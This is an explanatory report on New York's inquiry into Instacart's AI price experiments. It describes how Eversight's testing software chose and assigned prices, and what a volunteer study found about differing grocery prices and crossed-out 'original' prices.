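# New York's inquiry into Instacart's AI price experiments

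## Instacart, its prices and the ways a price can differ between shoppers

On January 8, 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, demanded information from the grocery delivery company Instacart about experiments that had shown different customers different prices for the same goods. She told Instacart to hand over its pricing agreements with retailers and brands and to explain how it chose the customers in its experiments. Godoy reported for Reuters that James also warned the company that it may have violated New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which requires online retailers to disclose when they use consumers' information to set prices.

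Her demand followed a December 2025 study by the economic think tank Groundwork Collaborative, the product-testing nonprofit Consumer Reports and the nonprofit news organization More Perfect Union. Volunteers added the same groceries from the same store to their Instacart carts at the same time, and often saw different prices. Instacart ended the experiments later that month. It says it assigned the prices at random and complies fully with the law. Judging that answer requires knowing who sets prices on Instacart and how two people can get different ones.

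### How an order works and who has a stake in its price

Instacart, founded in 2012, lets people order from stores that they could also visit in person. The customer picks a store on the website or app, fills a cart and chooses pickup or delivery. Instacart then typically passes the order to a gig worker, who collects the items from the shelves and, for a delivery, drives them to the customer. Instacart calls these workers "shoppers", but here the word means the customer. In some stores, the store's own employees collect the items. The goods come from the same shelves that in-store customers use, so each price on Instacart can be compared with the price in the store.

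Instacart reported in its earnings release for 2025 that it partnered with more than 2,200 retail banners (store names such as Safeway or Costco), which together had nearly 100,000 stores. Customers placed nearly 300 million orders in 2024. The company also supplies retailers with software for their own online shops and sells advertising to product makers.

Four parties therefore have a stake in the price of a carton of eggs. The retailer wants the sale and the profit on it. The brand, the company whose name is on the package, wants people to choose its product over the one beside it, and may pay for a discount or an advertisement to persuade them. Instacart wants orders because it collects fees on them. Service fees alone can add as much as 15%, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). High prices can hurt Instacart, which in its 2026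 pricing principles called cost one of the biggest barriers to wider use of online grocery shopping. The shopper wants a low price, but also one that she can compare with others and plan around. Much of the complaint from Groundwork Collaborative and its partners is that people cannot comparison-shop when prices are opaque, or budget when prices are unpredictable.

Instacart says on a customer help page that retailers set the item prices on its marketplace and that some of those prices differ from in-store prices. The company describes itself as a technology business, not a retailer, and compares a storefront on its app to a physical shop whose owner chooses the price tags.

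That description does not fit every store on the app. Target told the researchers that it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not dictate the prices that appeared there. Instacart then acknowledged that it used software to copy Target's public prices and added a markup to offset its "operating and technology costs." It was still testing how much to add during the study, and said those tests had since ended. Because Instacart chose the markup and two of the five stores in the study were Target stores, the retailer's freedom to set its own prices cannot explain everything the volunteers saw.

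### Markups

A markup is the amount by which a price on Instacart exceeds the price in the store. If a dozen eggs cost $4.00 in the store and $4.40 on Instacart, the markup is 40 cents, or 10%. Any delivery or service fee is added on top of the markup.

Some retailers mark up their prices on Instacart, and others charge the same as in the store. In FOX 7 Austin's *Instacart ending price test program after backlash*, Instacart explains that retailers use markups to help cover the cost of installing its technology and offering same-day delivery. Instacart says it encourages them not to. Hy-Vee and Raley's dropped their markups early in 2026, and Fareway and several local grocers followed. Instacart reported in a post on affordability that other national grocers have tried in-store prices in cities such as Chicago, Dallas and Nashville. The company also says that retailers without markups grow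 significantly faster on its platform. But grocers that drop their markups may also be promoting online sales in other ways, and the comparison does not separate the effect of that promotion from the effect of lower prices.

A markup alone does not make Instacart customers pay different prices. Everyone who orders the eggs pays $4.40, which is more than the store charges. But a grocer that marks up its prices can vary the markup between customers, while one that promises its shelf prices online has to show everyone the same price. Instacart told the researchers that only ten of its retail partners ran price tests and that all ten already applied markups.

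### Four pricing practices and a carton of eggs

Public argument about Instacart has run together four practices that work differently. The same carton of eggs can illustrate all of them.

*Dynamic pricing*, in ordinary use, means that a price moves over time with demand or supply. A carton of eggs might cost $4.59 on a quiet Tuesday and $4.79 on the Saturday before a holiday. The seller needs data about the market, such as how fast the eggs are selling and how many cartons remain, but not about the buyer. Everyone who looks at the same moment sees the same price. Instacart promises in its pricing principles that it will never change item prices this way, though its fees can vary with delivery distance, basket size and delivery speed.

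The term "dynamic pricing" has caused trouble because people, including Instacart, use it loosely. Groundwork Collaborative and its partners found the company's website advertising its price-testing software as a way to "continuously drive growth with dynamic pricing." When Instacart announced the end of the tests in December 2025, it said they "were not dynamic pricing." The two statements are consistent only if the advertisement meant any price that software keeps adjusting and the announcement meant a price that follows supply and demand. New York's statute has its own, broader definition.

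In a *price test*, or pricing experiment, a seller shows different prices for one product to different shoppers, who may be shopping at the same moment, to learn how price affects sales. At one Safeway store in Washington, D.C., the study's volunteers saw a dozen Lucerne eggs at $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 and $4.79. The seller needs a way to divide shoppers into groups and a record of what each group buys, but does not need to know who the shoppers are. Under randomized assignment, chance decides who sees $3.99 and who sees $4.79, as it decides who receives the drug in a medical trial.

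Instacart gained the ability to run price tests in 2022, when it bought Eversight, a maker of AI pricing software, and it offered the tests to retailers from 2023. It told the researchers that it randomly assigned customers to test groups by product category and location, and that most customers saw the standard price. It also compared the tests to those that retailers have long run in their physical stores. A grocer running such a test might charge $4.59 for eggs in one branch and $4.79 in another, but everyone in the same branch sees the same price. On Instacart, two people ordering from the same branch at the same time could see different prices. In December, the company announced an end to price differences within a store, but retailers on Instacart can still vary prices from store to store.

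*Personalized pricing*, which critics call surveillance pricing, means setting a price for a particular person using data about that person. A seller might charge $4.79 to a customer who has bought the same eggs every week for a year without looking at another brand, and $4.28 to one who switches whenever something is cheaper. Again the two can see different prices at the same moment, but now because of what the seller knows about each of them. The Associated Press, in its report for Fortune, listed income and shopping history among the data that can be used to set such a price. In *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026), Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, added search history and what a person hovers over online.

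A company can combine a price test with personalized pricing. For example, it could run a separate experiment on each age or income group, find out which groups will keep buying at a higher price, and then charge those groups more. The study reported that Instacart is able to use age, household income, purchasing history and similar data in its experiments. Instacart denies ever doing so, and having the capability doesn't show that it did. But the possibility explains why calling the tests experiments did not settle the matter for the attorney general, and why she asked how the company picked the people in them.

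With a *targeted promotion*, the listed price is the same for everyone, but selected shoppers get a discount or coupon. The eggs are $4.79 on both phones, and one customer gets 80 cents off. Sellers usually select people by their past behavior, so the data is often personal. Instacart told the researchers that brands using its advertising product "may use behavioral data" to shape discounts and offers. Its website described offers that retailers and brands could aim at new customers, people who live close to a competing store, or people with particular in-store shopping habits. It also described offers that depend on the weather, which is not information about the shopper.

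Instacart regards this last practice as fundamentally different from surveillance pricing because it uses data to lower a price. The distinction has some merit, since the discount starts from a price that everyone can see and the person who gets it knows that it is a discount. But one customer still pays $3.99 and the other $4.79, and a seller could produce the same totals by setting two personal prices. A discount also doesn't prove that anyone is paying less than before, because whoever controls the listed price can raise it before handing out coupons.

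Lawmakers have had to draw this line too. The New York City Council exempted "bona fide discounts and rewards" from its own ban on surveillance pricing, passed in November 2026, as Smalley reported. Clark (2026), in *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*, reports a dispute over the state legislature's bill, the One Fair Price Act. The Business Council of New York State, a business lobby, argues that the bill's wording would stop companies from giving certain discounts to particular customers, and James's office, which helped write the bill, disputes that reading.

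### Why the distinction matters in New York

If one shopper sees eggs at $3.99 and another sees the same eggs at $4.79, in the same store and the same minute, ordinary dynamic pricing cannot be the reason, because supply and demand are the same for both. The two prices alone do not show whether the difference was random or based on the shoppers' purchase histories. An outsider would have to compare many shoppers or obtain the company's records to find out.

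In the study, neither demographic traits nor past use of Instacart explained the price differences in any statistically meaningful way. This is consistent with Instacart's claim of random assignment but does not prove it, because a company holds far more data about its customers than a short survey can collect. Instacart's records would be better evidence, and James has asked for much of the relevant information in them.

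The answer matters legally because the Disclosure Act applies to prices set using personal data, and charging two shoppers different prices for the same carton of eggs does not by itself trigger it. The law firm Proskauer reports in *Your Data, Your Price* that James's office takes the position that a company must make the disclosure when an algorithm uses a consumer's behavior and other personal data to inform the price at checkout. Personalized pricing clearly fits that description. A randomized price test is much harder to classify, because it may charge one customer more than another, which is what angered people, without using any information about either of them.

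Instacart's notice to New Yorkers did not make clear whether a customer's personal data had affected the price of an item such as eggs. Godoy reported that on some store pages, the company posted the state's warning that an algorithm had set prices using the customer's personal data. It then explained that some prices or fees might vary because of randomized tests, that it used personal information such as the delivery address to calculate fees, and that it offered some personalized incentives.

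### Timeline

- September 1, 2022: Instacart announces its purchase of Eversight.
- 2023: Instacart begins to offer price tests to retailers.
- November 10, 2025: The Disclosure Act takes effect, the date given in PYMNTS's *New York Demands Information From Instacart About Algorithmic Pricing Experiments*.
- December 2025: Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union publish their study.
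- December 22, 2025: Instacart ends all item price tests on its platform.
- January 8, 2026: James sends Instacart her request for information.
- June 2026: The state legislature passes the One Fair Price Act, which now needs the signature of Governor Kathy Hochul, as Campbell (2026) reported in *NY lawmakers vote to ban 'surveillance pricing,' but digital price tags survive*.
- December 1, 2026: The Business Council's call for a veto is in the news, in a report by Bolt (2026), *NYS Surveillance Pricing bill could limit discounts; Business Council urges veto*.

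## How Instacart's price tests worked

Instacart paid $59 million for Eversight in 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *Instacart shuts down dynamic AI pricing experiments following scrutiny of its tests* (2025). Eversight, based in Palo Alto, California, had built its business on physical stores and on brands such as Coca-Cola, Hershey's and Mars. Its software tried different prices on real customers and measured what they bought. Without such tests, a grocer that has charged $3.49 for the same mustard for three years has no record of sales at any other price, so it can only guess what would happen at $3.29 or $3.69. Eversight advertised in *What's New* that its "micro-experiments" could measure price sensitivity even for products whose prices had never changed.

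Instacart has not published the design of the tests it ran on its app. The public evidence is mainly its product pages, its statements during the controversy, and *Systems and methods for price testing and optimization* (US 10,915,912), a patent Eversight received in 2021. The patent is the most detailed account of how Eversight thought a price test should run, but it concerns physical stores, and companies often patent more than they build.

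### Choosing products and prices

In one version of the patented method, the software tests only the products that bring in the top 80% of a category's revenue and leaves the rest to ordinary pricing rules. For each tested product, it picks one price above the current price and one below. The retailer sets limits, which can include a minimum profit margin, a maximum price, a permitted gap from a competitor's price and a rule that every price must end in 9 or 4.

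The patent illustrates the search with a product that sells for $1.99. The software may change a price by at most about 10% at a time, and it has measured no response from shoppers to differences of less than three cents. It therefore starts with $1.79 and $2.19. Suppose $1.79 earns more than $1.99. The software next tries $1.65 and $1.89, and $1.89 does better. It then tries $1.85 and $1.95, and $1.85 does best. The search stops because any further change would land too close to a price the software has already tried.

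*Empowering world class brands and retailers*, the Instacart page that sold Eversight to grocers, described a similar procedure, with prices moving up and down "in controlled ranges" that depend on the goals for each category. It gave no figures for the ranges. If the patent's 10% limit applied in both directions, a $1.00 item could cost one shopper 90 cents and another $1.10, a gap of 22%. That is close to the largest gap the volunteers found, 23%, but this may be a coincidence.

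### Assigning shoppers

Eversight's patent describes a method that assigns stores, not individual shoppers, to groups. Its main example is a chain of 66 stores that wants to set prices for butter and margarine. The software divides the stores at random into three groups of 22. One group charges the current prices, one charges ten cents less, and one charges ten cents more. Everyone in a given store pays the same prices, and the groups swap prices every week.

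"We're not treating people differently," Eversight's co-founder, Jamie Rapperport, told the technology news site VentureBeat before Instacart bought Eversight. He said the software showed all customers in a store the same prices and never exceeded the manufacturer's suggested price.

On Instacart, the tests showed different prices to customers of the same store. According to the patent, online retailers may be able to test prices on individual consumers, which removes much of the risk that an unrelated event will distort the result. In a December 2025 post rebutting the study, Instacart said that it had randomly assigned customers to groups "based on product category and store location." Some customers then temporarily saw a price slightly above the pre-test price, and others saw one slightly below it.

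That wording fits several designs. Instacart might have randomly assigned customers to a price group separately for each category, so the same customer could get higher prices for cereal and lower prices for dairy. Or it might have used one random assignment to set a customer's prices across the whole store. Instacart has not disclosed how many groups a test had, what share of customers went into each or how long a customer stayed in one.

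The process was only partly random. Someone, or some software, chose which stores and products to test and which prices to try. A spokesperson told Fox Business, in *Instacart’s AI pricing experiment drives up costs for some shoppers, study says*, that a customer might see slightly lower prices on everyday essentials such as milk or bread, and slightly higher prices on products where shoppers are less price-sensitive. A company can pick those products deliberately and still randomly choose which customers see the new prices.

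The choice of store can also indicate who the customers are. According to Eversight's patent, a physical store's customers select themselves by geography, which gives insight into their demographics and economic standing. A test confined to stores in wealthy neighborhoods would reach mostly wealthy customers, even if it assigned them to groups at random. No public evidence shows that Instacart chose stores this way.

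### Recording purchases

In a physical chain, the data comes from the cash registers. Eversight's patent describes software that totals each store's sales by day, then discards records where the store did not charge the price it was told to, because store managers do not always follow instructions. The software then adjusts for influences on sales other than price. For example, eggs sell faster before Easter, frozen desserts sell faster in hot weather, and a promotion on one brand takes sales from the brand beside it.

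An app makes much of this work unnecessary because it can display the test price without anyone changing a paper tag. Dividing shoppers instead of stores also makes the comparison more reliable, since customers in the different groups order from the same store on the same day, and a heat wave or a holiday affects them all alike. But it also made the tests look unfair, because those customers were shown different prices.

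To learn anything from the tests, Instacart had to at least match each sale to the price the buyer had seen. To calculate a purchase rate, it also had to count the people who saw the price and did not buy. Instacart has not said exactly what it recorded or how long it kept the records.

Instacart says that it does not use "user-level behavioral information about individuals" to set item prices. That can be true of a test that assigns each person's price at random and then adds up what each group bought. Instacart says the purpose is to learn how price-sensitive consumers are "at a macro level." The tests still needed aggregate data on customers' behavior, because purchases are a form of behavior.

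### Estimating price sensitivity

Economists measure price sensitivity with the *price elasticity of demand*, which compares the change in the quantity sold with the change in price that caused it:

price elasticity = percentage change in quantity sold ÷ percentage change in price

The result is normally negative, because people buy less of a product when its price rises. An elasticity of −0.5 means a 10% price increase reduces the quantity sold by about 5%. At −3, the same increase reduces it by about 30%.

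In this invented example, a grocer pays $3.00 for a jar of jam, sells it for $4.00, and wants to know whether $4.40 would be better. The software shows each price to 5,000 randomly chosen shoppers.

| | Current price | Test price |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $4.00 | $4.40 |
| Shoppers who see it | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Jars sold | 500 | 425 |
| Purchase rate | 10% | 8.5% |
| Profit per jar | $1.00 | $1.40 |
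| Total sales | $2,000 | $1,870 |
| Total profit | $500 | $595 |

The price rose by 10% and the quantity fell by 15%, so the elasticity is −15% ÷ 10%, or −1.5. The higher price reduces revenue but increases profit, because the grocer has 75 fewer jars to pay for and earns 40 cents more on each jar sold. If price had no effect on purchases, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in a hundred tests. With 100 shoppers in each group, the same purchase rates would mean ten jars sold against eight or nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

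If the grocer cares most about profit, it now charges everyone $4.40. It can expect to sell 850 jars to 10,000 similar shoppers for a profit of $1,190, compared with $1,000 at the old price. The price no longer varies between shoppers, but for half of them it is 40 cents higher than it was during the test.

If only 300 people had bought the jam at $4.40, the elasticity would have been −4 and the profit $420, so the grocer would have kept the price at $4.00 and might then have tested $3.80. Instacart emphasizes this possibility when it says that the tests help retailers see where to "invest in lower prices" for all customers. The method favors neither higher nor lower prices, since the outcome depends on how shoppers respond and what the retailer wants. Instacart has not published how many of its tests led to price increases and how many led to cuts.

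### Testing many prices at once

A supermarket sells thousands of products, and testing them one at a time would take years. On its product page, Instacart described how Eversight avoided this problem. Any one shopper would see price changes on only a few products and "only by a small margin," but across many stores the changes would create "an orthogonal array of data points." Instacart also told retailers on the page, "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment."

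An orthogonal array is a plan for varying several things at once so that the effect of each can still be separated from the others. Suppose the same grocer wants to test two prices each for jam, peanut butter and bread. There are eight possible combinations, but four groups of shoppers are enough:

| Group | Jam | Peanut butter | Bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | Low | Low |
| B | Low | High | High |
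| C | High | Low | High |
| D | High | High | Low |

To find the effect of the jam price, the grocer compares groups A and B, which saw the low price, with groups C and D, which saw the high one. Each pair includes one group that saw the low peanut butter price and one that saw the high price, and the same is true for bread, so the effects of those prices cancel out. The grocer can use the same shoppers to measure the effect of the peanut butter price by comparing A and C with B and D.

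Twenty products with two prices each have more than a million possible price combinations, but an orthogonal array can separate the effect of each product's price with 24 groups. This method assumes that the effects add up, so its results can be misleading if, say, cheap bread changes how people respond to the price of jam. Checking for such combined effects takes more groups.

Eversight's patent names two related kinds of plan. In a *D-optimal design*, a computer searches for the set of price combinations that gives the most precise estimates overall, which helps when the retailer's rules forbid some combinations. A *Box–Behnken design* uses three levels of each price, so the software can detect a curve as well as a straight line.

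Varying many prices together also shows how one product's price affects sales of another. If a higher price for one brand of butter sends people to another brand, the retailer keeps some of the sales that the first brand loses. Economists call this effect *cross-price elasticity*. In the butter example, the software fills in a grid with one row and one column for each product. The diagonal cells show how each product's sales respond to its own price, and the other cells show how they respond to the price of every other product. The patent advises against filling in such a grid for a whole store, because the price of butter has almost no effect on sales of cereal.

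### From estimates to a recommended price

With the grid complete, the software looks for the best set of prices for the category as a whole. The patent states the problem in mathematical form:

maximize eᵀΔx, subject to Ax ≥ m and x ≤ c

Here *x* is the list of prices and Δ*x* the list of changes to them. Multiplying the changes by the elasticities, *e*, predicts how sales will respond. *A* contains profit margins, *m* is the minimum margin that the retailer's category manager demands, and *c* is the highest price allowed for each product. The software looks for the price changes that would increase sales the most without breaching the margin minimum or the price limits. The retailer can choose another goal. According to the patent, the usual goal is profit, and in the butter example the retailer gives margin far more weight than sales.

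In the next stage of the butter example, a small group of stores keeps the original prices while the others test the estimated best price or a price slightly above or below it. Later, nearly half the stores charge the best price and the rest continue as comparisons, an arrangement that can last "in perpetuity," according to the patent. VentureBeat described a simpler rule, in which the software waited at least a week and then suggested making a new price permanent if it had raised sales by a statistically significant amount.

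Instacart called its tests short-term but advertised "automated, continuous testing" on its product page. Both descriptions can be accurate, because each test may last only a few weeks while new ones keep starting, so that a regular customer goes from one test to another.

### What the AI did

Instacart says on its product page that advances in AI allow software to design, launch and evaluate experiments automatically, covering "millions of price permutations." Together, the page and the patent describe software that chooses test prices, estimates elasticities and calculates the best prices within the retailer's rules. The patented method estimates elasticities with generalized linear models, a family of statistical methods that includes ordinary regression and is much older than the current AI boom. A later application under the same name, *Systems and methods for price testing and optimization*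 (2023), uses machine learning models for that step. Neither technique requires a profile of the individual shopper, though either could use one. Which models Instacart ran and what data it fed them are not public.

It is also unclear how much a person at the retailer decided. Eversight's *Continuously Drive Revenue & Profit Growth Across Your Store Network* describes software that "recommends" price changes, which suggests that someone approves them. A grocer could also approve a set of rules once and let the software choose every price within them.

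Lozo (2025), in *Instacart may be jacking up your grocery prices using AI, study shows*, reported that Costco had accidentally sent Consumer Reports an email between itself and Instacart that called the pricing practice "smart rounding." Instacart had already used the name publicly in a letter to shareholders about the last quarter of 2023. It described "Smart" Rounding as a machine learning tool that improves "price perception" (how expensive shoppers believe a store to be) and increases sales, and said that about a dozen retailers were using it.

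Accounts of what the smart rounding tool does vary. Its name suggests that it chooses the final digits of a price, for instance changing $4.62 to $4.59 or $4.69. TechSpot's *Instacart's algorithm is quietly charging people different prices for the same groceries* says it changes prices in fractional increments to test how sensitive consumers are to price. But *Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), a presentation by two people who worked on the study, puts the differences from smart rounding at 10% or more. Rounding $4.62 to $4.69 raises the price by less than 2%. Either the tool did more than its name implies, or people used the name loosely for the whole testing program.

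### The advertised gains

Instacart claimed that Eversight's pricing software could raise a grocery store's sales by 1% to 3% and its "incremental margins" by 2% to 5%. Groundwork Collaborative and its partners describe incremental margins as the extra profit from each additional sale. For a chain with $1 billion in annual sales, the sales gain would be $10 million to $30 million a year. Instacart also told shareholders that the tools had brought some major grocers millions of dollars a year in additional sales.

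These figures come from the vendor. A footnote on the product page attributes its claims to results from a sample of product categories in which retailers had set different goals, and warns that individual results may vary. It does not state how many retailers were included or what the results were compared with. The figures also do not show how the gains arose. A store's sales can grow because lower prices attract more buyers or because people keep buying at higher prices, and shoppers would judge the two very differently.

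### Personal data and targeted discounts

Instacart has consistently denied that it or its partners used personal or demographic data to set item prices. It has not publicly named the ten retailers that ran tests, and in March 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked it to identify them.

Gardner and Gedye contrasted the denial with the company's patents, which mention purchase history, age, gender, household size and income. Instacart replied that patents use "overly broad language to preserve optionality," meaning that they cover things a company might someday want to do. The Eversight patent partly supports this reply. Its demographic examples concern promotions. In one, a company offers the same 30% discount on potato chips to professionals aged 35 to 40 who earn $30,000 to $50,000 a year, and to others of the same age who earn $100,000 to $150,000, and compares their responses.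 The legal claims, which define what the patent protects, cover only the testing of ordinary prices. They mention sales records, weather and randomly assigned stores, but not the characteristics of individual shoppers.

The separation is not complete, however, because according to the patent, material in any one part should also apply to the other parts where relevant. Instacart also had personal data it could have used, which Gardner and Gedye report it obtained from Acxiom and Epsilon, two large data brokers. None of this shows that it used such data in a price test.

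Instacart acknowledges that brands may use data on shoppers' behavior to shape discounts. Eversight's patent cites an estimate that makers of packaged goods spend 17% of their revenue on promotions. A brand may reimburse the retailer for all or part of a discount, so the shopper can get a lower price without the store paying for it.

Some of these offers reach people inside physical stores. In a 2023 letter to shareholders, Instacart described its Caper Cart, a shopping cart that uses cameras and AI to recognize items placed in it. A screen on the cart shows the customer's shopping list and "personalized promotions." Groundwork Collaborative and its partners say the offers can depend on the customer's location in the store and what Instacart knows about her history. Two people using Caper Carts could therefore pay different amounts for an item with the same shelf price.

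Instacart also makes electronic shelf labels, called Carrot Tags, which let a store change its prices remotely. According to the product page, Eversight worked with both electronic and paper labels. When the researchers asked whether stores used Carrot Tags for price tests, Instacart answered that the tags were "not currently integrated" with the testing software. Gardner and Gedye report that the wording about electronic labels disappeared from Instacart's website shortly afterward.

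When Instacart ended its price tests in December 2025, it told the magazine that grocers and brands could still test promotions on its customers, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. The two kinds of test may differ little. In the invented jam test, the grocer could list the jam at $4.40 for everyone and give half of its shoppers a 40-cent coupon. Some would pay $4.00 and others $4.40, as before, and the grocer would learn much the same thing. Shoppers without the coupon might never know it existed.

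### Who set the price

Instacart says that retailers have "full control" over the base prices of their items. For its ten testing partners, this is probably true of the price at which a test began. The retailer also decided to run tests and set the limits, but Eversight's software chose prices within those limits, and a random draw determined which customer saw which price. A volunteer who saw eggs at $4.79 may therefore have seen a price that nobody at the grocery chain had chosen.

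In Target's case, by contrast, Instacart copied the retailer's public prices and added a markup. Shoppers at the same Target store saw different prices because of Instacart's own experiment with the size of that markup. The count of ten retail partners appears to leave out Target, which says it is not a partner.

In a December 2025 letter, Robert Garcia, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, asked Instacart how it sets prices, and how it and the retailer divide the extra revenue when a product costs more on the app than in the store (House Oversight Democrats, 2025). A company that keeps part of a markup has a reason to test how high the markup can go. Instacart has not published how it divides the extra revenue with the ten retail partners that ran tests.

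## What the shopper study measured and found

Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union had no access to Instacart's software or records, so they compared the prices that volunteers saw for the same groceries at the same time. This method can prove that prices differed, but it gives weaker evidence of why they differed or how much the differences would cost a family over a year.

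### Five shopping tests

The researchers ran five tests in September 2025, each at a different store: a Safeway in Seattle, two Safeways in Washington, D.C., and Targets in Saint Paul, Minnesota, and North Canton, Ohio. In four of the tests, volunteers joined an hour-long video call, where researchers helped them open an Instacart account if they had none, choose the store and find each product. For the fifth, a local nonprofit helped recruit volunteers, who sat together in a conference room about a mile from one of the Washington Safeways and shopped on their own devices. In all five tests, the volunteers took screenshots of the prices but bought nothing.

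The shopping list had 20 products, most of them packaged. It included national and store brands of cereal, saltines, oats and pasta, along with Cheerios, potato chips, ketchup, peanut butter, snack bars, tortillas, sliced turkey, eggs, baby carrots and one Honeycrisp apple. Some products were unavailable, so three tests compared only 18 or 19 items.

The volunteers chose to pick up their orders so that delivery would not affect the totals. For Target, they entered the store's own address as the delivery address. The researchers recorded item prices and cart totals but not taxes or service fees. Everyone in a test gave the same location, so distance could not explain differences in price. But this also meant the researchers could not tell whether a customer's delivery address affects what she pays.

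Of the 437 participants, 193 provided usable data, 179 from the video calls and 14 from the conference room. Groundwork Collaborative and its partners say some people would not open an account or had trouble with the screenshots, while others chose the wrong product size or a Target in Minneapolis instead of the one in Saint Paul. Losing more than half of the sample has little effect on the central finding, since two usable screenshots of the same eggs at different prices are enough to show a difference. The loss matters more for estimates of what share of customers saw each price.

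In November, the researchers ran a smaller check in which 88 volunteers looked up two products at 15 retailers. They found similar price differences at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts Farmers Market, but left these results out of their averages. The other retailers may still have been testing prices on products the volunteers didn't look up.

None of the five test stores was in New York, and the researchers did not publish the locations of the November check, so the study does not document any price at a New York store. Instacart's notice to New York customers, which mentioned randomized price tests, is better evidence that the tests reached the state. The September tests took place before the Disclosure Act took effect on November 10.

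### Differences on single items

The volunteers saw more than one price for 74% of the items. Some items had as many as five prices at once. A 9-ounce box of Wheat Thins at the Seattle Safeway had at least four:

| Price of Wheat Thins | Share of volunteers who saw it |
|---|---|
| $3.99 | 8% |
| $4.31 | 8% |
| $4.69 | 22% |
| $4.89 | 62% |

The highest price was 90 cents, or 23%, above the lowest. The largest gaps in the study were all about this size, including those for peanut butter and sliced turkey at the same store and for Safeway's own corn flakes and saltines in Washington. The average gap was 13% among items with more than one price, and just under 10% when items with a single price are included.

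Price gaps ranged from 7 cents to $2.56, according to Money Digest's *Consumer Reports Investigation Says Instacart Might Be Charging You More*. A larger percentage gap did not always mean a larger dollar gap. Store-brand pasta at the North Canton Target varied by 20%, or 24 cents. A ten-pack of Clif energy bars in Seattle varied by only 13%, but that was a $2.56 difference, with some volunteers charged $19.43 and others $21.99.

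The shares in the table are based on few volunteers. Seattle had 39 complete carts, so its 8% share represents three people. Even if the volunteers had been a random sample of the store's Instacart customers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 20%. For the 62% who saw the highest price, the true share could be anywhere from slightly under half to about three-quarters.

Small samples can also miss prices. If Instacart showed a price to 5% of customers, there is about one chance in seven that none of 39 volunteers would see it, and about an even chance that none of the 14 in the conference room would. So these products may have had more prices at these stores, and wider gaps between them, than the study found. The 74% figure can't be generalized to the rest of Instacart, because it describes one short list of groceries at five stores from two chains.

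### Cart totals

Price differences on single items partly cancel out in a full cart. One volunteer whose cart had the lowest total still saw the highest prices for peanut butter and carrots. This is partly why the gap between the cheapest and most expensive carts, which the researchers put at about 7% on average, is smaller than the gap on a typical item.

Seattle had the widest gap, with the most expensive cart costing $9.59 more than the cheapest for the same 20 items. Groundwork Collaborative and its partners listed totals of $114.34, $119.85 and $123.93, but the list is incomplete. Money Digest, relaying a Consumer Reports article, adds $122.15 and $122.45. Three of the 39 volunteers had the lowest total.

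The published totals for all five stores give these gaps:

| Store | Lowest total | Highest total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Target, North Canton | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |
| Safeway, Washington (first store) | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Safeway, Washington (second store) | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |

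These average 6.3%, a little below the researchers' figure. Missing totals might explain the discrepancy. For example, the researchers found at least four price groups at every store but published only three totals for the second Washington store. A missing total above or below those three would widen that store's gap. Or the researchers may have averaged only the four video-call tests, which gives 6.7% and rounds to 7%. The study does not give the calculation. This small discrepancy does not change the conclusion that the same cart could cost noticeably different amounts.

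### Price groups

The researchers expected totals to differ, but they also found that volunteers at each store clustered into what the study calls price groups. Each group had two or more people who saw the same price on every item and therefore had the same total. At the Saint Paul Target, 97% of the volunteers fell into one of seven groups. About a quarter had the lowest total, nearly another quarter had $83.82, and 5% had the highest. Gardner and Gedye report four to eight groups per store.

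The software must have assigned prices in sets, because the volunteers fell into only a small number of groups. About 15 of the 20 products had more than one price. If the software had drawn each of those prices separately, even two possible prices per product would have produced more than 32,000 combinations, and hardly any two volunteers would have matched.

Instacart has not said whether it assigned each customer to a group once for the whole store or separately for each product category. Separate assignments for cereal, crackers, pasta, eggs and so on would soon produce dozens of combinations. Between four and eight groups fit a single assignment better, or perhaps separate assignments in only two or three categories. The researchers also noticed that some volunteers saw higher prices across most categories, whereas separate assignments would tend to give each person a mix of high and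 low prices.

With packages, high and low prices do not fully offset each other within a customer's order. Someone in an expensive group pays more for much of the cart, and a low price on peanut butter that day does not make up the difference.

### One sale price, several "original" prices

Some items had the same sale price for everyone but different "original" prices, the crossed-out figures that show how much a customer is supposedly saving. At the Seattle Safeway, everyone saw Premium saltines on sale for $3.99, but the crossed-out price was $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69 depending on the volunteer, so the apparent discount ranged from 33% to 40%. At one of the Washington Safeways, a bottle of Heinz ketchup cost everyone $4.99 but had four original prices between $5.29 and $5.59.

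These items do not count toward the 74%, because people would have paid the same price. The software may therefore have been varying prices on more products than that. Instacart may have been testing the regular price of saltines when a sale began. The sale price would then have replaced the test prices, while the crossed-out prices still differed. The researchers wrote that the reason was unclear, and Instacart has not publicly explained it.

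Money Digest says the practice violates the Federal Trade Commission's guides on deceptive pricing, but the researchers write only that it "may run counter" to them. Under the guides, a discount can be deceptive if the original price is fictitious. Screenshots from one afternoon don't show whether it was. If the store had a single regular price for saltines before the sale, at least two of the three crossed-out figures were false, but if the test had already put customers on three different prices, each figure could have been true for the people who saw it. TechSpot reports a broader complaint from Laura Smith, legal director of the nonprofit Truth in Advertising, who said that pricing algorithms are speeding up false discounting and creating a sense of urgency.

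This part of the study has received less attention than the findings on eggs, but Instacart may find it harder to defend. A retailer can learn how people respond to a price by charging it. By telling two people they are saving different amounts on the same $3.99 box, the retailer can learn how they respond to the size of a discount, but it may also mislead at least one of them about how good the deal is.

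### Who saw the higher prices

The researchers checked whether the prices people saw were related to their age, race, gender or income, or to how often they had used Instacart. They first compared group averages, such as the average price shown to men and to women, and tested whether the differences were larger than chance would produce. They then used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one characteristic while holding the others constant. They did this for whole carts and for single products. The differences they found were small and not statistically meaningful.

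The finding about past use comes only from the two Target stores, because the researchers did not collect shopping histories in the Safeway tests. At Target, Instacart itself was testing its markup on the store's prices, so the study has no evidence on whether past use affected prices in the tests that Instacart ran for its retail partners.

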